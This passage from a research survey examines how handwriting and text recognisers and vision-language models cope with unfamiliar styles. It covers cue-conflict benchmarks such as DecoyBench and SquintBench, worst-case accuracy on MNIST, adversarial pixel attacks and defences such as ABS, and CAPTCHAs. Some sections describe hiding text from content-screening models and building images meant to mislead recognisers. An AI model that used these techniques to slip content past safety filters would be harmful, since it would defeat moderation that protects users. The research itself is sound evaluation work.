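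Two of the English collections, IAM and Bentham, provide another check. IAM has 657 modern writers, while Bentham has only one writer but more lines to train on. All eight recognisers read the French letters of RIMES better after training on IAM, by 20 to 28 percentage points. The number of writers could explain the difference, and so could the fact that IAM and RIMES are both modern. The vocabulary of modern letters may also contribute, but it seems unlikely to account for so many points when the test letters are in French.

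Results from training on 4,000 fonts also suggest that variety of style helps. When CRNN was trained on real handwriting from a collection other than IAM, its lowest error on IAM was 34.9%, after training on Bentham. Training on English text in the fonts reduced the error to 11.9%. The artificial set had about ten times as many lines, so variety of style may not explain all of the improvement.

The supplement also includes three vision-language models, LLaVA 1.6, Kosmos-2 and InstructBLIP, which were not trained on these collections. Their character error rates were between 75% and 95%. All three are much older than the leading models of 2025 and 2026, so these results are weak evidence of how well current models read unfamiliar handwriting.

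In single-letter tests such as Synbols, a classifier can't guess a letter from its neighbours. For whole lines, a tester can get a similar result by having different people copy the same passages, then training on some writers and testing on others. Tests also need a better measure of the distance between styles. The font classifier that Lacoste and colleagues used to find near-duplicates could provide one, by treating fonts it often confuses as similar. Sorting the test fonts by their similarity to the nearest training font would then show whether accuracy falls as the fonts become less similar.

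## Do models and people use the same visual cues?

A model and a person can recognise a font's letters equally well while using different features. One may use the edges of the strokes and the other where the ink is darkest, and their scores will differ only when a style changes one of these features and not the other. A cue-conflict test deliberately makes such a change, so the answer shows which feature the model or person used.

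### Texture against shape

The best-known test of this kind used objects instead of letters. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) combined the outline of one picture with the surface of another. For a cat with an elephant's skin, ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on the ImageNet photographs, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and none of its top three answers was a cat. People mostly went by shape. The same network design also learned to go by shape when Geirhos and colleagues trained it on restyled copies of ImageNet.

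Testers usually summarise the answers as

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

where $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither drop out. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network matching the shape on 8% of images and the texture on 2% gets the same shape bias, 0.8, as a network matching them on 80% and 20%. The first network recognises almost nothing.

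The human side of the 2018 comparison has problems too. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to name the shapes and textures in the 2018 images. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures. Some people in the original experiment may therefore have chosen the shape because they couldn't recognise the texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that those people answered by clicking on icons of each object's silhouette, which may have nudged them towards shape. The texture also filled the background, which gave the networks more of it to detect.

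Burgert and colleagues removed one visual cue at a time instead of putting two in conflict. They smoothed away texture, or cut the picture into squares and shuffled them to break up its shapes. Without texture, a ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy. After a shuffle of 36 squares, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mostly on small pieces of shape. However, shuffling also creates false edges where the squares meet, which may explain some of the drop. A ResNet-50 with modern training kept 62% after the same shuffle, which suggests that the weakness comes largely from training rather than design.

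Later models rely more on shape. OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two families of models trained on very large image collections, prefer shape on the clearer images that Kim and colleagues made. Burgert and colleagues found that models trained on images with captions came closest to people. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a similar shift in smaller image networks trained with guidance from language. In vision-language models, the wording of the question also affects the balance between shape and texture. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that neutral questions often gave much the same balance as questions about shape, while questions about texture moved the answers towards texture.

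The 2018 result therefore describes only the networks and images tested, and applying it to the models of 2026 would be a mistake. It is also of little use for understanding reading, where texture rarely matters. A test of reading needs two conflicting shapes that are both real letters.

### Sharp contours and soft shading

An ordinary printed letter has the same shape in its fine and coarse detail. In the Fourier transform described earlier, thin sharp lines consist largely of short waves of brightness, or high spatial frequencies, and soft shading consists of long waves, or low spatial frequencies. A hybrid image combines the fine detail of one picture with the coarse detail of another. Oliva and colleagues showed in 2006 that what people see in such an image depends on how far away they stand.

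Decoy Font, which the company Mixfont released in July 2026, applies this to text. It draws one letter in thin outlines and another in soft shading in the same place. For example, the outlines might read SORRY ROBOT and the shading HAPPY HUMAN. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) used the font to build DecoyBench, a set of 300 images. The two texts in each image have the same number of words and characters, on average about four words and 17 characters.

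Ten people and six vision-language models read the images at 512 by 512 pixels and again at 64 by 64. The models received one of two prompts. The plain prompt asked for all the text in the image. The guided prompt explained that there were two layers, and told the model to read the contours first and then to ignore them and read the shading as if the image were blurred. The table shows the percentage of texts that each reader got exactly right, with the guided prompt for the models:

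| Reader | Contours, 512 pixels | Shading, 512 pixels | Contours, 64 pixels | Shading, 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.7 | 96.3 | 0.0 | 98.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 94.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 97.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 99.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 95.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.7 |

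With the plain prompt, the models read none of the shaded texts correctly at 512 pixels, but between 93.7% and 100% of them at 64 pixels. People read both texts completely in 96.0% of the large images.

These people could evidently identify letters from either coarse or fine detail, but that doesn't show which they use for ordinary print, where the outline and the shading belong to the same letter. To find out, an experimenter would have to remove one range of spatial frequencies at a time from ordinary letters and measure when people start to make mistakes.

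İncidelen and colleagues also scored partly correct answers. If $d(a,b)$ is the smallest number of edits that turns text $a$ into text $b$, counted as for the character error rate, the similarity is

$$1 - \frac{d(a,b)}{\max(|a|, |b|)}$$

With the guided prompt, the similarity between the models' answers and the shaded text rose as high as 0.32, from almost zero with the plain prompt. İncidelen and colleagues found some answers with a few correct letters, and conclude that the models were picking up a partial signal. They may be right, but unrelated texts also have some similarity. SORRY ROBOT and HAPPY HUMAN share a Y and a space in the same positions, which is enough for a similarity of 0.18. Much of the rise could therefore come simply from the models offering a second text. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite returned an average of 1.99 texts per image and got none of the shaded ones right, so its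 second texts were mostly made up.

### Why a smaller image was easier to read

Shrinking an image from 512 to 64 pixels per side replaces each 8-by-8 block of pixels with roughly its average value. The shortest wavelength the small image can represent is two pixels, which corresponds to 16 pixels in the large one. Thin contours fade into their surroundings, but shading survives because it changes gradually.

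Shrinking an image adds no information, so the large image must have contained everything the models needed to read the shaded text. Their scores at 64 pixels show that they can recognise the letters once the contours are gone. Their failure at 512 pixels therefore seems to result from which cue they used rather than from an inability to recognise soft letters.

İncidelen and colleagues didn't include a control showing the shading alone at 512 pixels, so the size of the soft letters may have caused part of the difficulty. *When MLLMs miss what humans read* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on this. Its collection, SquintBench, contains 1,076 pictures, mostly profile photos, from a system that screens images for banned content. Web addresses, contact details and slogans are hidden in the broad light and dark areas of these pictures. People can read such text by squinting,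 which gives the collection its name.

Peng and colleagues blurred the pictures without shrinking them and gave them to Qwen3.5-9B, an open model. Its score, a similarity measure from 0 to 100, rose from 26 by 5 to 14 points, depending on the strength of the blur. They then limited the model to 64 tokens (the units into which it divides an image) per picture. With the number of tokens fixed, stronger blurring raised the score from 29.2 to 67.0. Fine detail seems to interfere with reading coarse letters, even when the size of the model's input stays the same.

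They also looked for the hidden text inside the model by training simple classifiers on the features that Qwen computes from an image before it begins to answer. Given one picture with hidden text and one without, the classifiers ranked the one with text higher about 96% to 98% of the time. On a similar measure, where guessing gives 50%, they reached only 72% for telling ten Chinese characters apart and 61% for ten Latin letters. The features therefore showed that text was present but held little usable information about which characters it contained.

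Results from further training support this. When Peng and colleagues trained only the language part of the model on hidden text, its score rose to 29. Training only the part that processes images brought it to 71, and training both brought it to 89. If the DecoyBench models work in a similar way, that would explain why instructions to ignore the contours did so little. A prompt can change how a model uses its image features, but it can't restore letters that those features barely record. Calling this a model's "choice" of cue is therefore a little misleading, because image processing may largely determine which cue the model uses before the instruction has any effect.

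DecoyBench has other limits, which İncidelen and colleagues acknowledge. All 300 images use one style of Decoy Font with English text. The study used ten participants, six models and two image sizes, and didn't vary the contrast between the layers. Varying it would let researchers measure how strongly each reader depends on each layer, instead of getting an all-or-nothing result.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes such a measurement for a different conflict, in which an image and a sentence disagree slightly about the same quantity. If $\sigma_I$ and $\sigma_T$ are the typical errors a model makes from the image alone and the text alone, an ideal reader would give the image the weight

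$$w_I = \frac{1/\sigma_I^2}{1/\sigma_I^2 + 1/\sigma_T^2}$$

In all six models tested, the weight on the image rose with the ideal weight. Letters can't be averaged, because there is nothing halfway between an S and an H. But a tester could fade the contours in small steps and record the contrast at which people and models switch to using the shading.

### Larger models and image tools

The six DecoyBench models did not include the largest ones available, so the benchmark doesn't show whether those do better. The evidence on Decoy Font itself is anecdotal. Its maker showed GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 an image that people read as "sleep early", and both reported only the decoy, "binge shows", according to Dezeen's *Decoy Font by Mixfont* (2026). The Gemini model had its reasoning mode on. Creative Bloq's *This optical illusion font was created to baffle AI* adds failures by Claude Fable and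 GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, but also mentions users who claim to have guided models to the hidden message by explaining how the font works.

In a forum thread called *Decoy Font*, two users posted replies from GPT-5.6 Sol that found HAPPY HUMAN under SORRY ROBOT. The image is the font's public demonstration, and one reply mentioned Mixfont's font by name, so the model may have found the answer on the web. The other user had told the model there was a hidden message. These cases show that a model can sometimes give the right answer, but not that it read the shading.

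SquintBench tests larger models more systematically. The table gives their scores on the original pictures and on two shrunken versions:

| Reader | Original | One-eighth size | 40 by 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six people | 98.6 | | |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.5 | 38.2 | 68.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.3 | 22.4 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2 | 27.9 | 44.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.3 | 8.1 | 6.3 |

The larger models did no better than the small open one. Shrinking the pictures helped only two of the four models, whereas it helped every model in DecoyBench. The pictures are more varied than DecoyBench's, and in nearly all of them about half the letters and characters are Chinese, which lowered the scores of the three commercial models. GPT-6 Astra's scores are particularly hard to interpret. It scored zero on 947 of the original pictures, and for 561 of those it replied that it couldn't read the text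 or view the image. Some of these replies may have nothing to do with the letters.

Results on another collection, HC-Bench, conflict. *SemVink* (2025), which introduced it, reports that models recognised between 91% and 100% of the hidden content after the images were shrunk to between 32 and 128 pixels. Peng and colleagues shrank the 56 HC-Bench images that contain hidden text, and general-purpose models scored 9 to 34. Two people who were allowed to squint recovered the text in 36% of the images on average. The prompts or the scoring must have differed a great deal, since older models are unlikely to have read text that most people couldn't. Until somebody resolves this conflict, HC-Bench is poor evidence that models miss what people can read.

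An image tool could let a model change its own view, as a person does by leaning forward or stepping back. *SemVink* found that telling a model to zoom in or out made no difference, which makes sense if the model still receives the same pixels. Actually zooming works much better, at least for small text. In *Know When to Zoom* (2026), it raised GPT-6 Luna's score from 38.6 to 70.2, Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 72.4 to 81.0 and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 68.1 to 83.0.

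DecoyBench requires the opposite operation. A model with a tool that shrinks images could probably read both layers, since it can read each layer at one of the two sizes. But it would have to look for a second layer, and the models that answered "there is no text in this image" on SquintBench pictures showed no sign of doing so.

### Spliced idioms and overlaid words

An earlier study seemed to find an even wider gap. In *Visible Yet Unreadable*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) took 100 four-character Chinese idioms, cut the characters in half and joined parts of different characters into new glyphs. They also took 100 eight-letter English words, such as "hardware", and printed the first four letters in red with the last four in green on top. They report that ten people read everything correctly. No model got more than 5.2% of the idioms exactly right, and the best model on the English words,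 GPT-5, scored 20%.

Whether this tests robustness to style depends on which symbol is meant, the character or the idiom. A glyph made from the left half of one character and the right half of another has no correct label as a single character. The idiom can still be identified, because someone who knows it can work out which characters the pieces came from. That makes the task closer to picking an idiom from a known list than to reading an unusual typeface.

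In the overlaid words, every letter keeps its ordinary shape and colour separates the two halves, but two letters occupy the space of one. The test is reasonable because people often have to read overlapping text, such as a form partly covered by a stamp. However, it changes only the layout, so it doesn't show how well a model recognises unfamiliar letter shapes.

Knowledge of words may also have helped the models on the English task. Across all models and prompts, they recognised "keyboard" 56% of the time and "computer" 39% of the time, but never recognised "dendrite" or "checksum". Zhang and colleagues attribute such differences to how much the letters overlap. The easier words are also more common, although no model recognised "hardware", which is common too.

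The prompts put the models at a disadvantage. Each prompt for the English words ended by telling the model to answer with "no explanation or thinking", and two of the three Chinese prompts asked for the text alone. These instructions may not switch off a model's internal reasoning, but they do stop it from solving the task in the obvious way, by writing out the red letters, then the green ones, and then joining them. People were free to do this in their heads. The detailed English prompt also wrongly described the halves as "diagonally fused", when they were overlaid in two colours.

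Zhang and colleagues are also inconsistent about the human score, which they give as 100% for every condition but elsewhere describe as near-perfect. Their results don't include the confidence intervals or the record of individual confusions that their methods section promises. People may well be much better than models at this task, but the study doesn't establish by how much. The models it tested, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are also well behind those of late 2026, and a repeat that allowed reasoning and a colour filter could give very different results.

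### Reading a font and naming it

Somebody who has read Arial for thirty years may not know what it is called. Reading a font and naming it are separate abilities, and a model can likewise have the first without the second. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reading ≠ Seeing*, tested 15 vision-language models on 250 images of text in 26 fonts and four scripts. They asked four multiple-choice questions about each image, on its font family, size, style and colour, where style meant regular, bold, italic or bold italic. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models:

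| Model | Family | Size | Style | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.8 | 52.4 | 33.6 | 100.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.0 | 44.8 | 28.0 | 97.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8 | 50.0 | 31.2 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 36.8 | 39.2 | 28.8 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on 3,000 examples | 52.8 | 60.0 | 30.4 | 100.0 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

Zhou and colleagues describe the models as near-perfect at reading text but largely blind to typography. These findings are consistent, because a model that recognises characters regardless of style doesn't need information about the font. Networks that learned to recognise characters in Synbols lost much of that information. A low score for naming fonts is therefore no evidence that a model will misread text set in them.

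The models may be able to see the differences despite the low score. Brief training on 3,000 examples raised Qwen's score for font family by 16 points and for size by 21. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model's image features already contained this information and that the model lacked only the names. Its score for style hardly improved, and they suggest that models may need a different design to judge whether a stroke is thick relative to the normal weight of its font.

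Some of the questions would be difficult for people too. Text in an image file, for example, has no fixed point size, because that depends on how large somebody displays or prints the image. Zhou and colleagues compared the models with guessing, not with human readers, so their study doesn't show that models and people differ. A test without font names would be fairer, such as judging whether two words are in the same font.

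Zhou and colleagues' most interesting evidence comes from a cue conflict. In an independent test with 15 fonts, some images show the name of one font printed in another. All the Qwen models scored 6.7% on these images. The researchers take this to mean that the models answered with the font named in the text instead of the one it was printed in. Guessing would also give 6.7%, so the score alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but counting how often the wrong answers matched the name in the text would.

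*FontBench* (Benson, 2026), a separate test with almost the same purpose, casts doubt on the idea that current model designs can't handle style. It tested models on six properties of text images in 50 popular web fonts: font family, broad category, weight, modifiers such as italics, letter spacing and line height. GPT Astra got all six right for 40.1% of the images, far ahead of the other models. Without the font's name, its score was 83.2%. It therefore judged both the weight and the modifier correctly at least 83.2% of the time, although a model that always answers "regular" could also do well if most of the images are regular. Astra named the font in just under half of the images where it got everything else right, so most of its remaining difficulty was with the name.

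### Conditions for a fair comparison with people

A difference in score between people and a model means little if the two did different tasks. The studies above differ in at least four ways that could affect the result: the instructions, the image each reader received, the time allowed and the amount of practice.

Instructions can help either side. The silhouette icons in the 2018 experiment may have led people to favour shape. On DecoyBench, people's instructions mentioned that an image might contain more than one text, while the plain prompt asked the models for "all text phrases". The guided prompt gave the models more information than the people had, including that there were two texts, which may be why some models invented a second one. In *Know When to Zoom*, seven models given printed codes far too small to read mostly said that they couldn't read them.

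People and models given the same image file may not receive the same visual information. The people in DecoyBench, unlike the models, could squint or sit back from the screen, which removes fine detail much as shrinking the image does. Software may also resize an image before the network processes it. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, the preprocessing enlarged both of the shrunken versions to about 256 by 256 pixels. Reporting only the size of the original file may therefore misstate the resolution that the model processed.

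Time limits have varied just as widely. Burgert and colleagues showed people each picture for a fifth of a second, then a pattern of noise to interrupt further processing. This suits a comparison with a network that processes an image in a single pass. The people in DecoyBench had as long as they liked, so a fair comparison would let the models reason for longer. İncidelen and colleagues asked the models for answers without commentary and don't report how much reasoning the models used.

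Practice is probably the most serious problem for DecoyBench. Each participant read 60 of the images, at both sizes. Anyone who saw the small version first already knew the shaded text when the large version appeared. Participants who saw the large version first would still have learned within a few images that the shading contained something to find. A model that receives each image in a separate request can't learn this way. Practice can also improve models' scores a lot. The training on hidden text raised Qwen's SquintBench score from 27 to 89, though its score on a test of ordinary documents fell from 95.9 to 93.0.

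A fairer version of DecoyBench would show each person only one size of each image, from a fixed distance, and record the first few answers separately from the rest. The models would take the test twice, once with a fixed image and once with a tool for shrinking and blurring it. The first run would compare what people and models notice unaided. The second would test whether a model uses the tool without being told to.

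## Does average accuracy carry over to styles chosen to cause errors?

Average accuracy estimates how often a model fails when styles occur by chance. Someone who wants the model to fail, such as a spammer hiding a web address from a filter, can try many styles and keep one that causes an error. Worst-case accuracy, which requires a correct answer in every style, measures how well the model performs against such a person.

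### One average and three worst cases

Let $c_{is}$ be 1 if the model reads symbol $i$ correctly in style $s$, and 0 if it doesn't. For $n$ symbols and $m$ styles, the two measures are

$$A_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{s=1}^{m} c_{is}, \qquad A_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{s}\, c_{is}$$

Suppose a model reads 1,000 Chinese characters in 50 fonts, with 99% accuracy in each font. It makes 500 errors on 50,000 images. The average is 99% however those errors fall, but the worst case depends on which characters they affect:

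| Pattern of errors | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The same ten characters fail in every font | 99% | 99% |
| Errors are independent | 99% | about 60.5% |
| No character fails in more than one font | 99% | 50% |

The middle figure is $0.99^{50}$, the chance that a character is read correctly in all 50 fonts if errors are independent. Real errors rarely are, since a complicated character is probably hard to read in many fonts. Without knowing the pattern of errors, we can say only that worst-case accuracy lies between 50% and 99%. Adding fonts can only lower it or leave it unchanged, so the figure means little without the list of fonts tested.

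### Rotated and shifted digits

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measured both kinds of accuracy on MNIST. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to three pixels in each direction. For each digit, they tested 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal positions and five vertical positions. Each handwritten digit in the test set counts separately, because a classifier may still recognise one person's 4 after changes that make it misread another person's.

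An ordinary convolutional network read 99.31% of the unaltered digits correctly, and 94.23% after one random change. It read 26.02% correctly under every one of the 775 combinations. If the errors were independent, almost no digit would have been read correctly all 775 times, so the errors cluster on certain digits. About 10% of the digits were misread under at least a fifth of the combinations, but most of the others were also misread under at least one.

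Rotation and shift lowered accuracy much more together than separately. The worst rotation alone reduced it to 70.98%, and the worst shift alone to 89.80%. If the two had acted independently, about 64% of the digits would have been classified correctly under both. A tester who checks slant, weight and size one at a time could therefore miss the styles that cause the most errors.

The result also depends on how thoroughly the tester searches. Trying ten random changes per digit gave a worst-case accuracy of 73.32%. Engstrom and colleagues also repeatedly adjusted the angle and position in whichever direction raised the loss. After 200 steps, this found fewer errors than the ten random changes, leaving accuracy at 79.84%, because the search got stuck where small adjustments made no difference. Even the 26.02% from the grid search may be slightly too high, since a finer grid might find more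 errors.

### Training on the hardest changes

Ordinary augmentation minimises the average loss over styles. To improve the worst case, a designer can instead minimise the highest loss in a set of styles $S$:

$$\min_{\text{weights}}\; \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\max_{z \in S}\; -\ln p_y\big(f(y,z)\big)\right]$$

Searching all 775 combinations for every training image would take far too long. Engstrom and colleagues picked ten at random each time and trained on the one with the highest loss, which made training about six times slower. The table compares this with ordinary augmentation. The wider range allows 40 degrees and four pixels in training, while the test stays the same:

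| Training | Unaltered | One random change | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.31% | 94.23% | 26.02% |
| Augmented | 99.53% | 99.35% | 95.79% |
| Augmented, wider range | 99.34% | 99.31% | 96.95% |
| Hardest of ten | 99.48% | 99.37% | 97.32% |
| Hardest of ten, wider range | 99.42% | 99.39% | 97.88% |

Ordinary augmentation removes about 94% of the worst-case errors, and the remaining differences hardly show in average accuracy. Training on the hardest of ten versions shifts accuracy on random changes by only 0.02 points, but it cuts the worst-case error from 4.2% to 2.7%. Widening the range of ordinary augmentation slightly lowers average accuracy but raises worst-case accuracy, so choosing the network with the better average would mean choosing the less robust one.

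Engstrom and colleagues also tried test-time augmentation, taking a vote over the network's predictions for several randomly altered copies of each image. This raised worst-case accuracy to 98.47% for the last network in the table but lowered it from 26.02% to 18.80% for the ordinary network. The copies are rotated by up to 15 degrees, and the original digit may already be tilted by 30, so voting probably helps only when training has covered most of the resulting angles.

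These results support the view that varied training images are enough, but only for changes that the designer can list, because the networks trained on the same kinds of change that the test used. Photographs were also much harder. On ImageNet, ordinary augmentation raised worst-case accuracy from 31% to only 33%, while training on the hardest of ten changes to each image raised it to 53%. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) applies the same measure to photographed house numbers, and claims that adding a penalty based on the worst change is enough to improve accuracy and robustness.

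### Visible restyling and tiny pixel changes

Most research on deliberately caused errors is about attacks that make many small changes to the brightness of individual pixels, rather than changes to style. In a photograph, these pixel changes can be too faint for anybody to notice. People can see that a letter has been rotated or restyled and still read it.

The usual defence against pixel changes is to train on them. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports a digit network that kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest pixel attacks in its tests. Engstrom and colleagues tested a similarly trained network on rotated and shifted digits. Its worst-case accuracy was 1.20%, compared with 26.02% for the network without this training. Most of the extra damage came from shifts. The two networks were about equally robust to rotation, but the worst shift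 alone cut the pixel-trained network's accuracy to 34%.

A defence against small pixel changes may not help against shifts, rotations or new styles, and vice versa, because the two sets of images barely overlap. Tests on MNIST often let an attacker change each pixel's brightness by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving a white stroke sideways by one pixel turns some white pixels black, a change of 1. This puts the shifted digit far outside the range the defence covers, even though a reader would hardly notice the difference. Changing the font or adding a texture can alter even more pixels. Conversely, training a network on rotated digits does not expose it to faint speckle. Engstrom and colleagues found that combining rotations and shifts with pixel changes reduced accuracy by roughly the sum of the separate losses.

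### Classifying a digit by reconstructing it

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) approached pixel changes differently in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. Their model, Analysis by Synthesis (ABS), measures how well each digit class can account for the whole image. It contains ten generators, each trained on images of one digit. Generator $G_k$ turns a short list of numbers $v$ into a drawing of digit $k$, and changing $v$ changes the drawing.

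To classify an image $x$, ABS searches for each generator's best imitation of it. Leaving out a constant, the score for digit $k$ is

$$s_k(x) = \max_{v}\left[-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert G_k(v) - x \rVert^2 - D(v)\right]$$

The first term penalises pixel-by-pixel differences between the drawing and the image, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the penalty. $D(v)$ penalises unusual values of $v$, so a generator cannot get the best score by producing a very odd 3 that looks like an 8. For each digit, the program tries 8,000 random values of $v$, takes the best and improves it in 50 small steps.

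ABS then converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\alpha s_k} + \eta}{\sum_j \left(e^{\alpha s_j} + \eta\right)}$$

Without $\eta$, this is softmax with scaled scores, which can give a confident answer even for a meaningless squiggle. Suppose there are only two possible digits and neither generator can reproduce the squiggle. If $e^{\alpha s_k}$ is 0.0001 for one digit and 0.00001 for the other, softmax gives the first a probability of 91%. With $\eta$ at 0.01, the probabilities are almost equal, which describes the image better.

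Schott and colleagues attacked ABS and several other models with many methods, limiting the size of the changes in three ways: the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes (at most 1.5), the largest change to any pixel (at most 0.3), and the number of pixels changed (at most 12). Binary ABS first rounds every pixel to black or white. The table shows accuracy when an attacker picks the most successful method for each image:

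| Model | Unaltered | Total size limited | Each pixel limited | 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Ordinary network with rounding | 98.5% | 3% | 64% | 38% |
| Network trained on pixel changes | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

No model does best in all three columns, so even among pixel changes, robustness to one kind is weak evidence of robustness to another. Rounding alone raises an ordinary network's accuracy from 0% to 64% in the fourth column, which suggests that it also accounts for much of Binary ABS's 77%. Rounding suits white digits on black. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that Binary ABS doesn't extend beyond greyscale images.

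Schott and colleagues argue, using sample images, that a digit altered enough to fool ABS tends to start looking to people like the digit ABS mistakes it for. If this holds generally, the model's errors would be closer to human ones. But ABS compares pixels, so all ten generators may struggle to reproduce a digit drawn in a new stroke style. This may be why ABS did worse than an ordinary network on the altered digits of MNIST-C. There is more reason to expect the Recursive Cortical Network to tolerate such changes, because it separates contours from surfaces.

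ABS is also slow and needs a separate generator for every class. A preliminary version for small colour photographs was only 54% accurate.

### Later criticism of ABS

A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is robust, because a better attack may exist. Attackers usually use the slope of the loss to choose their changes. Schott and colleagues could only estimate this slope for ABS, and they acknowledge that this might have given ABS an unfair advantage. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) therefore treats their figures as upper limits on its robustness. They also proved that no change below a certain total size can fool the model, assuming that the search always finds the best imitation. This guaranteed size averages 0.69, while the smallest successful changes they found had a median size of 2.3, so the model's real robustness lies somewhere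 in the wide gap between them.

*Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018) introduced another classifier based on generators and found it more robust than ordinary networks, but *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reduced its accuracy on MNIST to below 5% with an attack designed for it. The classifier also misread unaltered digits 5% to 10% of the time by chance, because it averaged over randomly chosen reconstructions. The 2020 paper leaves open whether its attacks would work on ABS. They may not transfer directly, because they targeted a component ABS lacks, which predicts the label from $v$.

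Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, raised a more basic problem. They made small changes that turn one digit into another for human readers, such as a 3 into a 5, and checked whether models changed their answers too. Forty people labelled the images. The table gives the share of images on which each model agreed with people's new answer:

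| Limit on the change | Ordinary network | ABS | Binary ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few pixels, about 26 on average | 80% | 58% | 47% |
| Each pixel by up to 0.3 | 33% | 14% | 0% |
| Each pixel by up to 0.4 | 51% | 18% | 8% |

The samples are small. Only 21 of 100 attempts at the 0.3 limit changed people's answers, so 14% and 33% probably represent three and seven images. Still, both versions of ABS and the networks trained on pixel changes did worse than the ordinary network in every row. These models had become too invariant and ignored differences that separate one digit from another.

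A model with a mathematical guarantee of accuracy can still fail on images chosen to cause errors. Tramèr and colleagues tested a model with a proven accuracy of at least 87% for any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On 50 images that one of them had altered by hand within that limit, the model's labels matched people's only 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it relied on the original label still applying after the change.

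Pixel distance doesn't match what people see. Slanting a 7 can change more pixels than turning a 3 into a 5, so no single limit on pixel distance allows every change that preserves the digit and excludes every change that alters it. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that always agrees with people is as hard as classifying the images perfectly, because one could then label any image by its nearest labelled neighbour. A network trained to be robust to style may also miss differences that matter. For example, one trained to ignore stroke length would confuse 士 with 土.

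### Text restyled to mislead recognisers

A program can test almost every rotation and shift, but there are too many possible textures, fonts and backgrounds to search the same way. Studies of restyled text therefore normally report whether an attack succeeded rather than the worst case.

In *Generative Adversarial Examples for Sequential Text Recognition Models with Artistic Text Style*, Liu, Cao and Zhang (2022) tested five recognisers on six-digit numbers and six-letter words with decorative textures. After training on such text, the recognisers read between 99.8% and 100% of it correctly. Versions designed to mislead them succeeded up to 100% of the time. In one example, a recogniser read 146535 as 521393.

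This gap between average and worst-case accuracy is very large, but the texture itself did not cause the errors, since the recognisers could read ordinary text in the same texture. The misleading versions closely imitate that text and hide small differences in the pattern. They therefore fall between visible restyling and tiny pixel changes. *What Machines See Is Not What They Get* describes an earlier attack on text recognisers, which Liu and colleagues class as purely pixel-based. *Attacking Sequential Learning Models with Style Transfer Based Adversarial Examples* claims to mislead a recogniser by changing only the style of an image, without affecting how people read it.

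Decoy Font, discussed earlier, is a more recent visible style made to mislead. Unlike these attacks, it leads a model to report text that is really in the image.

### CAPTCHAs

Distortion alone no longer stops programs from solving text CAPTCHAs once they have trained on enough examples of it. In 2013, *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reported 99.8% accuracy on the hardest reCAPTCHA text. *Deep-CAPTCHA* (Noury and Rezaei, 2020) reported about 98% to 99% on other text CAPTCHAs.

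Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Text CAPTCHAs Using Adversarial Examples*, combined random fonts and backgrounds with pixel changes chosen to mislead recognisers. They claim high usability and a failure rate below one in a million, where a failure is a puzzle solved by a program. Confirming that rate by direct testing would require about three million puzzles with none solved. If they instead multiplied the error rates for separate characters, the figure depends on the same assumption of independence as the 60.5% in the example above.

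Chen, Jiang and Chen (2020), in *StyleCAPTCHA*, relied on new styles arriving faster than an attacker could learn them. Their puzzles contain no text. A user sees ten faces redrawn in an artificial texture and sorts them into people and animals. The website keeps changing the texture, and chooses each new one so that a classifier trained on the earlier ones would be of limited use. They measure this as

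$$1 - H(C \mid D)$$

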